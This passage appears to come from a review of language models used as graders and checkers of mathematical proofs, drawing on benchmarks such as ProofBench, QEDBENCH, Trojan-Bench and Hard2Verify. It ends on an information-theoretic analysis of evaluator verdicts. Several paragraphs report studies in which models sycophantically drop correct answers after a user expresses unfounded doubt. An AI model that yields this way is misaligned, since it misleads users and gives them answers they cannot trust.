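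Published scores can make assisted grading look more accurate than it is. Luong and colleagues built a grader, ProofAutoGrader, by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 solvers had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages on the harder half of their problems, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The same model put only 44.3% of proofs in the right class when it graded without the solution or guidelines.

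The difference comes partly from the aids and partly from averaging. Each solver's average covers 30 problems, so grades that are too high on some proofs and too low on others largely cancel out. If the evaluator raises every solver's average by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change. ProofAutoGrader can therefore rank solvers well and still be unreliable on a single proof. Luong and colleagues recommend human checks on individual grades, because the grader sometimes misses high-level logical errors or marks down unconventional but correct solutions.

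The same problem shows up in university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven evaluators then graded the same proofs with a marking scheme for each problem. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, passed a similar share, 72.2%, but disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five. It passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

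The strongest evaluator in that study, GPT-5.2 Pro, accepted 38.0% of the wrong proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. All the evaluators had to give a score before writing a justification, as in DIANOIA, which may have made them less accurate. Errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores and those of Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to rise slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting, which has nothing to do with correctness.

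Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalized advanced theorems used without proof. The experts had not used this scheme, so an evaluator that followed it closely should have agreed with them noticeably less. But the correlation with the experts' scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The evaluator apparently kept grading mostly by its own standard, so a marking scheme can help an evaluator a great deal without controlling how strict it is.

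Trojan-Bench, from October 2026, is the most recent direct comparison of blind and assisted grading. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each meant to lower the score by a particular number of points. Two human annotators graded the 48 flawed solutions that resulted. Most of the text in each solution is sound, so an evaluator can't rely on a general impression of quality.

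Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models and report results for 14 of them on these 48 solutions. Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the agreement between two sets of grades with the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

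The best blind evaluator reached a kappa of 0.53. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model fell short of 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. When the most frequent grade from 16 runs was used, the two aids together raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, or about a quarter. Small models such as GPT-5-mini lowered this average. They did worse with the aids than without them because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

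Even with both aids, the models differed widely. Under one set of instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.45 and Kimi-K2.5 0.28. Gemini graded 1.4 points too high on average and Kimi more than 2 points too high. MABGrader, a procedure in which the model argues for each possible grade before choosing one, raised Gemini to 0.63. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.28 is hard to attribute to chance.

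### How far experts agree

All these studies treat the experts' grades as ground truth, but experts disagree with each other. Trojan-Bench's two annotators gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their kappa was 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts grade a sample of flawed proofs written by a language model. The two experts gave the same grade 51% of the time but never differed by more than one point.

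An evaluator therefore can't be expected to match human grades exactly on a 0–7 scale. A perfect evaluator could still have a kappa above 0.76 with a single annotator, because only the annotator's grades would contain mistakes. If the annotators' mistakes are independent and about equally large, its kappa with either of them would be about 0.86. The best blind score, 0.53, is well below both figures, so human disagreement can't explain most of the shortfall.

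More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs in ProofBench, and their grades were within one point of each other on 87.5% of those. With both aids, o3 came within one point of the experts' grade on 76.5% of proofs, and without them on 49.5%. This comparison slightly favors o3, because its grades were compared with ones the experts had already agreed on through discussion, which are less noisy than one expert's first opinion.

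Experts agree more often on whether a proof is simply correct. Ospanov and colleagues cite a figure of about 90.4% for competition proofs. Suppose that two experts make mistakes independently and equally often, at a rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.904

which gives an e of about 0.05. A perfect evaluator would then agree with a single expert about 95% of the time. On olympiad proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy of 87.7% may be closer to the measurable limit than it looks. The limit rises when several experts settle on a grade together, as Gonzalez and colleagues arranged by bringing in a third expert whenever two disagreed.

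Some disagreements between graders are about how much a proof must spell out rather than whether its mathematics is correct. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than Gonzalez and colleagues' experts did. The experts accepted routine steps in standard integrals without written justification, but the evaluators did not. GPT-5.5's strictness on VerifierBench looks similar. Clearer instructions might correct such errors, but they would not help an evaluator that fails to detect a false inference.

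### Whether checking is easier than solving

Checking a proof is arguably easier than writing one, because a solver has to find the idea behind the proof, while an evaluator only has to follow it. If so, a modest model could reliably check the work of a much stronger one.

Proofs in prose weaken this argument because they leave gaps. To decide whether a gap is harmless, an evaluator may have to fill it, which means solving a small part of the problem. To award partial credit, it has to know how much of the problem remains unsolved. But a reader can find a false step without knowing how to prove the theorem, so Ospanov and colleagues overstate the case with their stronger claim that a blind evaluator must derive a correct solution itself before it can grade. Their claim is more plausible for proofs whose main fault is something missing.

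In an April 2026 study, Naik and colleagues compared two leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones. The commercial models are much better at solving problems, but their balanced accuracy at checking proofs was only about 10 points higher. Naik and colleagues conclude that checking doesn't require the strongest models.

The drop in balanced accuracy from 87.7% to 76.6% nearly doubles the average error rate, from 12.3% to 23.4%. It is also a large part of the range above guessing, which already gives 50%. Most of the difference came from grading wrong proofs. The smaller models accepted wrong proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average than the commercial models, but the two groups' error rates on correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

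Naik and colleagues separately measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three runs with the same instructions gave the same verdict. The smaller models trailed the commercial ones by up to 25 points, and the most consistent smaller model was 7.6 points behind the least consistent commercial one. Every model became more consistent when it reasoned more before giving its verdict. An evaluator can be consistent without being accurate, for example by accepting every proof. But a user who runs an inconsistent evaluator only once gets a verdict that another run could reverse.

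The smaller models failed in two typical ways. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there, which shows how solving can interfere with checking.

To find out whether the smaller models could detect these errors, Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for better instructions. The agent wrote 12 sets, each with a different approach, such as looking for false lemmas or asking what repairs the proof would need. On 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 sets led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in nearly every case. The strictest set alone found 108 of the errors. But some of the sets caused the model to reject more than a third of correct proofs, so finding the errors in flawed proofs doesn't show that the model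 can tell flawed proofs from correct ones.

A second search produced a set of 12 checks that accepts a proof if at least eight of the checks accept it. It raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their self-consistency by up to 15.9. The search had used only GPT-OSS-120B, but the other small models improved too, which supports the view that the original instructions had left some of their ability unused. Matching a leading model still took 12 calls to a small one.

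Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, hold the opposite view, that reliable checking of open-ended proofs needs the strongest models. They did not test this, but it led them to choose benchmark problems with known final answers, so that GPT-OSS-120B could do the checking. On this task, which is much easier than grading without the answer, its verdicts were right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, as judged by GPT-5.4 and by manual review where the two models differed.

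Kong and colleagues had 11 models attempt 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and judge 91 existing proofs for the same problems. The models' ranks as solvers correlated only weakly with their ranks in balanced F1 (0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Better solvers were clearly better at rejecting wrong proofs for the right reason (0.78), but tended to be worse at accepting correct ones (−0.49).

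GPT-5.5 shows both tendencies. It was the best solver, succeeding in 62% of its attempts, but it accepted only 53% of the correct proofs. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 36% of its attempts and had the highest balanced F1. Kong and colleagues used their own trained evaluator to grade the attempts, so the solving scores contain errors too. Luong and colleagues found a similar pattern. A version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad earned 65.7% of the points on their hardest proof problems, compared with 20.5% for o3. As a blind evaluator, Deep Think put 50.2% of proofs in the right class, compared with 54.0% for o3, although Deep Think's average error in points was slightly smaller.

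For weak solvers, checking a proof looks easier than writing one. On Kong and colleagues' 31 problems, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a correct proof in about 6% of its attempts, but rejected 32% of the wrong proofs for the right reason. For GPT-5.5, the strongest solver in the study, the figures were 62% and 64%. The two rates measure different things, and the wrong proofs were chosen to be hard to judge. Still, the results give no sign that GPT-5.5 found it much easier to catch a convincing mistake than to write a correct proof.

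## How well evaluators locate errors, and whether their criticism helps

An evaluator can correctly reject a solution but misidentify the error. In the pencil problem, it might miss the mistake, 6 × 24 = 134, and flag the correct calculation, 3 × 40 = 120. A solver that follows this criticism will change the correct calculation and keep the mistake.

Researchers test the errors an evaluator lists separately from its verdict on the whole solution. They may ask an evaluator to judge every step, to find the first wrong step, or to explain what is wrong with it. Explanations are the hardest to score because two people can describe the same fault in different words, so most studies measure only whether the evaluator locates the error correctly.

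### Judging steps and finding the first error

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 evaluators on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Annotators, most with advanced training in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it was false, lacked enough justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

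The table gives balanced F1, the same measure as for VerifierBench. In judging the whole solution, an evaluator's verdict is "correct" only if it accepts every step. In locating the first error, it must identify the exact step where a wrong solution first fails, or report no error in a correct one.

| Evaluator | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
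| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All six evaluators scored highest when judging whole solutions. That task is easier because an evaluator that rejects any step of a wrong solution gets the verdict right, even if the step it rejected was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 33 points when it had to name the first error.

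Part of that fall came from the instructions. When Pandit and colleagues had Gemini label every step and took the first one it rejected, its score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8. GPT-5's score also rose, from 69.7 to 75.7, but that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B dropped from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers advise users to try both methods with their own evaluator.

The weak evaluators failed mainly by accepting almost every step, correct or not. Pandit and colleagues examined some of Seed-OSS-36B's mistakes, including two flawed steps that it approved. In one, Gemini showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and then treated them as identical. (The polynomials x and x² are both 1 at x = 1, but they are not the same.) In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out.

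Evaluators that were better at solving hard problems generally caught more errors, so finding errors may require some ability to solve the problems. More reasoning also helped, raising GPT-OSS-120B's score for judging steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference.

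Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own solutions. On most problems, a model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because an evaluator that accepts every step would label the same share correctly as the solver wrote correctly.

An evaluator may locate an error correctly but misjudge what is wrong. Ma and colleagues found that their evaluator often described a false general claim as "missing justification" and gave the proof partial credit. A solver that acts on this criticism will look for a justification that doesn't exist.

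### Valid but unusual solutions

Evaluators can also report errors where there are none, even in simple algebra. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested three small open models on linear equations, where a program can determine exactly whether each step is valid.

Mazdarani and Toxtli generated correct and incorrect solutions in a standard style and an unusual one. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, a standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides, then subtracts 7, and then divides by 2 to get x = −6. An unusual but valid solution starts by doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. The researchers also generated "tricky" solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. They asked the models whether the final answer was right, whether the working was valid, and which step, if any, was the first invalid one.

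| Model | Valid standard solutions accepted | Valid unusual solutions accepted | First invalid step identified, all unusual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.3% | 24.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 16.1% | 14.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% | 14.7% | 19.8% |

(In the last column, "none" is the right response to a valid solution.)

The unusual working even affected judgments of the final answer, which a model can check by substituting it into the equation. Phi-4-Reasoning recognized the right answer in 99.4% of the tricky solutions in standard style, but in only 56.9% of the unusual ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models compare a solution with a familiar template instead of checking that each line follows from the previous one.

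That may be part of the explanation, but two results suggest that the test also exaggerates the problem. GPT-OSS-20B's scores on Hard2Verify imply that it accepted at least three quarters of the correct olympiad solutions, so it is odd that it rejected three quarters of valid solutions to linear equations, though Pandit and colleagues used the model's highest reasoning setting and different instructions.

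GPT-OSS-20B also gave contradictory answers. When Mazdarani and Toxtli took a majority vote over seven runs for each question, the model called 81% of the valid unusual solutions invalid but reported no invalid step in 96% of them. Some of the errors may therefore come from how the model fills in the required form.

After further training on 4,000 examples with written explanations, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 94.7% of the valid unusual solutions but rejected only 56.7% of the tricky unusual ones, down from 72.0%. The same training made Qwen3-14B less accurate on unusual solutions overall.

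### Checking a proof in pieces

In a long proof, an evaluator has to remember exactly what each earlier result established. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to make this easier by borrowing the structure of a Lean proof while keeping the mathematics in prose. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, and names the other modules it relies on. Circular chains of modules are not allowed. The model can then compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
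2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. It sees only their premises and conclusions, not their proofs.
3. In another call, the model collects the objections, drops those too minor for the chosen level of strictness, and traces the rest back to the original proof.
4. The system repeats the process several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

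In one Hard2Verify proof, the solver had proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proved statement but not the stronger one. The evaluator detected this error once the lemma was in its own module, next to the exact statement it cited.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular method with asking the same model to read the whole proof. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs on Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

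Errors in research papers were much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors, 109 in total. The modular method found more of these errors than reading the paper whole, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. Both also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real, because authors only disclose the mistakes they know about.

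A smaller test used 16 AI-written solutions to research problems, 13 of them flawed. Expert referees had agreed on all 16 solutions and identified 24 distinct errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of these errors and reading each solution as a whole found 54%, a difference of about three errors. For both methods, about three quarters of the reported errors matched one the referees had found.

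Language models also scored these results, which makes the figures less certain. For the papers, GPT-5.4 mini checked whether a reported location matched a known one, so an evaluator could get credit for naming the right lemma while giving a wrong reason. For the refereed solutions, GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into the list of 24 errors and then matched its own objections against that list. It may have matched its own objections too leniently, although this would probably have helped both methods.

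Rewriting a proof seems to help even without the separate checks. When the model read the rewritten Hard2Verify proofs in one go, it still did better than with the originals. But if the model repairs a faulty step without flagging it while rewriting, the later checks won't find the fault. The comparison with the original is meant to catch such changes, but the same model does the comparing.

### Invented errors

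Evaluators sometimes report errors that don't exist. For *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers at Brigham Young University and the University of North Carolina had a small Qwen3 model list the errors in parts of 85 solutions with wrong answers. A larger Qwen3 model, which was given the right answers, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be valid and the rest to be invented.

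This count is fairly lenient because it treats repeated errors and the consequences of earlier errors as valid. Every solution in the test also had a real error, and in a completely correct solution, any error the evaluator reports is invented.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using language models for research in economic theory, mentions two typical false alarms. An AI checker may object because it assumes a different convention from the work it is checking, or because a result lacks generality it doesn't need. The guide treats each objection as a lead to investigate, and notes that the person who sorts real errors from false ones can also make mistakes.

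### Criticism and the next attempt

Early studies found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside help. More recent experiments give the model feedback and measure whether its next attempt is better.

Feedback from an exact checker suggests how much a solver might gain if no criticism were false. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 121 competition problems in which the task is to construct a mathematical object with certain properties. One example is a 10 × 10 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3. Such a matrix is hard to find, but a short program can check every requirement and report which one failed.

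OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60.54% of these problems with feedback only on the format of its answers, and 66.94% when it also received feedback from the exact checkers. The 6.4-point gain means it fixed about one in six of its failures. Balunović and colleagues did not report how the model did with the same number of extra attempts but without the checkers' explanations, so the explanations may have contributed less than 6.4 points.

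The result applies to one model and one type of feedback. By September 2025, GPT-5 solved 82.0% of the problems without the checkers' feedback. The checkers report only which condition failed, while a good evaluator might also suggest a fix.

Detailed criticism can help much more when the critic knows the solution. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solvers up to ten rounds of feedback. On the 2024 AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed criticism from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had seen the correct solution, and Jiang and colleagues masked only the final answer, so its comments could reveal much of the method. Even so, the best solvers stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

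An evaluator without the solution can't reliably give this kind of advice, and an improved second attempt doesn't prove that its criticism helped, because the solver may have reworked the problem without using the criticism. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), researchers asked models to play students with particular misconceptions and then gave them feedback. The stronger models usually switched to the right answer even when the feedback addressed a different misconception.

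A fair test of whether criticism helps needs a placebo, such as criticism written for another solution. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a placebo-controlled study of small programming models, did not confirm that the content of the criticism helped. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that o3-mini and o4-mini gained 2% to 5% in answer accuracy after one round of criticizing their own work. That is only one or two more right answers on 40 problems, and a second try alone could explain them.

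The most informative comparison uses formal proofs. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) varied what a model saw before it retried a failed Lean proof. Sometimes it saw its failed proof, and sometimes Lean's error message, either the true one or one from another problem. The table shows how many theorems each model proved in four attempts.

| What the model saw, besides the theorem and an instruction to prove it | Qwen3.6-27B (167 theorems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 theorems) |
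|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 45 | 34 |
| A notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 | 35 |
| The notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The notice, the failed proof and its true error message | 40 | 12 |
| The notice, the failed proof and a message from another problem | 26 | 16 |
| The notice and the true error message | 41 | 30 |
| The notice and a message from another problem | 39 | 32 |

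Both models did worse when shown their own failed proofs. DeepSeek-Prover copied the failed proof in 60.8% of its new attempts, and Qwen did so in 16.6%. A failed proof of a different theorem did not have this effect, so being shown a bad proof does not by itself explain the decline.

For Qwen, the true error message undid most of the damage and a message from another problem helped much less, so the content of the criticism clearly mattered. But most of the benefit came from 50 failed proofs that Qwen had written in an outdated version of Lean, where the message showed that the syntax was wrong. On the other 117 theorems, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from true messages.

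Neither model did reliably better with any kind of feedback than by starting afresh. Li and Li also let each model make up to 64 attempts on a set of 11 theorems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it saw its earlier failures and their true error messages, and in 62.8% when it started afresh each time. That difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's was much larger, with 24.5% for repair and 75.3% for starting afresh. Repair also took more computation, because each prompt contained thousands of words of old attempts.

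An evaluator's criticism would usually be less reliable than Lean's error messages, because Lean does not report errors that aren't there. But those messages show where a proof fails to compile and rarely whether its plan is any good, so criticism in prose could be more useful for judging the plan. Models trained specifically for repair might also do better than the two Li and Li used, which had no further training.

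Other work also suggests that working from a failed solution can keep a solver from finding a correct one. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) includes a Putnam problem on which repeated repairs kept the same flawed chain of lemmas, while fresh attempts with the same amount of computation found a valid proof. The small Qwen3 model that listed errors had a similar problem. On problems it could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it had to continue from most of a wrong solution. Its lists of errors were about equally accurate whether or not it could continue successfully, so recognizing a mistake didn't mean it could avoid it.

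This could affect systems like DIANOIA, whose synthesizer reads the failed candidates and the reports on them. Giving the synthesizer only the criticism, or only the candidates the evaluator accepted, might work better, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Repairs that break correct solutions

In the cases discussed so far, every solution to be repaired was wrong. In practice, an evaluator also rejects some correct solutions, and the solver may then replace a right answer with a wrong one.

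How often revision breaks correct work varies. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a model translated statements into formal language and revised the translations after imperfect checks. On two sets of mathematical statements, the revisions fixed 8% and 16% of the translations and broke none. On a set of arguments in everyday language, they fixed 16% and broke 8%. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests samples of only about 25, so revisions may still break mathematical translations in rare cases.

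Criticism that only tells a model it is wrong can make it abandon correct answers. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model gave up 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. After the last stage of training, this feedback lowered accuracy by about 9 points compared with a neutral request to review the answer.

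An example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows how unfounded doubt can lead to a new arithmetic error. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to apply a rule 54 times and decide whether the result was above or below 93.5. The true result was 87. The model got 93, wrong but on the correct side. When asked neutrally for a final answer, it kept its choice. When a user claimed to be fairly confident that it was wrong, it recalculated and got 94, on the wrong side.

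How an evaluator words its criticism may matter as much as which errors it lists. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a study of causal reasoning, GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned none when given criticism of its reasoning that didn't also say the earlier answer was wrong. With 20 answers per model, this evidence is only suggestive.

Small changes in the wording of feedback can also affect how a model interprets it. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to infer a student's grade from a tutor's comments. Replacing "correctly identifies" in the comments with a verb such as "proves" could raise the inferred grade for the same proof from 0 to 5 out of 5.

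Long lists of errors can also lead models to rewrite code that was already sound. *Sage* (2026), a system that translates mathematics into Lean, reports that this happened when models saw more than 30 compiler errors at once. The system now shows the model five errors and tells it to fix the first. A revision that addresses every complaint can still fail by breaking something that worked before, as *Seq@K* (2026) reports for tasks outside mathematics.

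Whether repair is worthwhile depends on how often the evaluator is wrong and how many solutions were correct to begin with. Let r be the share of rejected wrong solutions that the solver fixes, and b the share of rejected correct solutions that it breaks. Repair increases the number of correct solutions only if

r(1 − F)(1 − p) > b(1 − T)p

The left side is the share of all solutions that repair fixes, and the right side is the share that it breaks.

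Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example (T = 0.9, F = 0.2) is used with a solver for which r is 6% and b is 27%, in line with the chemistry results. In a batch with 40 correct solutions out of 100, the evaluator rejects 48 wrong solutions and 4 correct ones. The solver fixes about three and breaks about one, for a small net gain. In an easier batch with 80 correct solutions out of 100, the evaluator rejects 16 wrong solutions and 8 correct ones. The solver fixes about one and breaks about two, so repair makes the batch worse.

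Better criticism would raise r, and more careful wording might lower b. A system can also keep the original solution and use the repaired one only if it looks better, but then the same fallible evaluator has to choose between them.

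## How much information a fallible verdict carries

Yang and colleagues argue that the type of checker limits how well a system like DIANOIA can choose among solutions. They measure a signal by how much it reduces uncertainty about whether a solution is correct, which combines T, F and the base rate into one number. They estimate that a good evaluator removes 75–85% of the uncertainty. Their results on GSM8K imply a much lower figure for the evaluator's verdict, and the argument that relies on these numbers has several gaps.

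### Entropy and mutual information

Let Q be 1 if a solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Before any check, a reader knows only the base rate, p. Entropy measures the reader's uncertainty in bits:

H(Q) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a solution's correctness is 1 bit when half the solutions are correct, as for a fair coin toss, and 0 when all are correct or all are wrong. When 10% are correct, it is 0.47 bits.

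Let S be the evaluator's verdict. The uncertainty that remains after seeing it, H(Q|S), is the average of the entropy after an acceptance and the entropy after a rejection, weighted by how often each occurs. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(Q;S) = H(Q) − H(Q|S)

Dividing this by H(Q) gives the share of the uncertainty that the verdict removes. A perfect evaluator removes all of it, and an evaluator with T = F removes none.

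Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a programming task on which 40% of the solutions are correct. A model judges them by reading, without running any tests. It accepts 85% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, rates chosen for the example. The calculation has five steps:

1. The model accepts 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.40 of all solutions and rejects the other 0.60.
2. Of the accepted solutions, 0.34/0.40 = 85% are correct, which leaves an entropy of 0.610 bits.
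3. Of the rejected solutions, 0.06/0.60 = 10% are correct, which leaves 0.469 bits.
4. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.610 + 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.525 bits.
5. The initial uncertainty was 0.971 bits, so the verdict carries 0.971 − 0.525 = 0.446 bits, or 46% of it.

The verdict carries only 0.446 bits, despite being right 88% of the time, because a confident mistake takes away a lot of information. The table splits the 0.446 bits among the four possible outcomes. In each row, the information is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability the reader gives to the truth after the verdict and the probability before it.

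| Outcome | Share of solutions | Probability of the truth before the verdict | Probability after | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 34% | 40% | 85% | +1.09 bits |
| Wrong, rejected | 54% | 60% | 90% | +0.58 bits |
| Correct, rejected | 6% | 40% | 10% | −2.00 bits |
| Wrong, accepted | 6% | 60% | 15% | −2.00 bits |

The weighted average is again 0.446 bits. Information can be negative in an individual case, where the reader would have done better to ignore the signal, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes of a closely related measure.

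### What Fano's inequality limits

In the early 1950s, Robert Fano derived an inequality that connects remaining uncertainty with errors. Let Pₑ be the share of solutions that a reader misjudges when making the best possible use of the verdict, and let h(x) be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. When there are only two possibilities, correct and wrong, the inequality is

H(Q|S) ≤ h(Pₑ)

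*Quantum information theory* gives a short proof. A reader sees the verdict and guesses Q. If they then learned whether the guess was wrong, they would know Q for certain. Their uncertainty about Q therefore can't be larger than their uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong, which is at most h(Pₑ).

Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate. In the example, 0.525 bits of uncertainty remain after the verdict, so a reader will be wrong at least 11.9% of the time, however they use it. The actual error rate, 12%, is close to this minimum because the reader is about as likely to be wrong after an acceptance (15%) as after a rejection (10%). If these chances were equal, the error rate would equal the minimum.

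The inequality sets only a minimum, so a reader with the same amount of information could have an error rate well above 11.9%. Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, discuss a separate result that limits the best possible error rate to at most half the remaining uncertainty, or 26% here. They also derive a tighter maximum for yes-or-no verdicts when the base rate is known, which is 18.4% here. The best possible error rate with a verdict that carries 0.446 bits at this base rate could therefore be anywhere from 11.9% to 18.4%.

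### Testing the 75–85% estimate on GSM8K

Yang and colleagues describe 75–85% as the empirical range for well-calibrated evaluators, but they give no calculation for it. The GSM8K figures used earlier (94.0% precision, 86.6% recall and an 83.6% base rate) allow a rough calculation. If "correct" is the positive class, recall equals T, and 1,000 solutions would divide as follows.

| | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Total |
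|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 724 | 46 | 770 |
| Evaluator rejects | 112 | 118 | 230 |
| Total | 836 | 164 | 1,000 |

F is still about 0.28. Of the 230 rejected solutions, 112 are correct, so a rejection is wrong 49% of the time. The verdict is right for 842 solutions (84.2%), compared with 836 for an evaluator that called every solution correct.

Before the verdict, the uncertainty is 0.644 bits. After an acceptance, 0.327 bits remain, and after a rejection, almost exactly 1 bit. On average, 0.482 bits remain, so the verdict reduces the uncertainty by 0.162 bits, or about 25%. These values are calculated from published figures, and Yang and colleagues do not report them.

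The result depends on what "recall" means. If the positive class is "wrong", the evaluator catches 86.6% of the wrong solutions, and 94.0% of its rejections are justified. The verdict would then remove about 69% of the uncertainty, still less than 75%. But this reading fits the reviewers' results poorly, because it implies that the verdict was wrong only 3% of the time, while the reviewers, who saw the evaluator's reports, misjudged 17.5% of the solutions. Under the first reading, the verdict was wrong 15.8% of the time, which is much closer to the reviewers' error rate.

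The base rate is also approximate, but under the first reading no plausible value would raise the share to 75%. A base rate of 80% would raise it to 31%, and a base rate of 50% would raise it to 56%. Reaching 75% would require fewer than about 5% of the solutions to be correct, which is implausible on GSM8K.

The estimate of 75–85% could still be right for the whole report, which includes a confidence score and a list of errors as well as the verdict. But even if the confidence score perfectly separated the correct rejected solutions from the wrong ones, the accepted solutions would still leave 0.252 of the original 0.644 bits of uncertainty, so the report would remove 61%. To reach 75%, it would also have to help a reader find wrong solutions among those the evaluator had accepted.

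Removing 75–85% of the uncertainty is a demanding standard. At a base rate of 50%, an evaluator that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right 96–98% of the time to meet it. The best average balanced accuracy that Naik and colleagues measured on olympiad proofs was 87.7%. At the same base rate, that accuracy removes between 46% and 55% of the uncertainty, depending on how the errors divide between correct and wrong proofs.

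### More information can come with more errors

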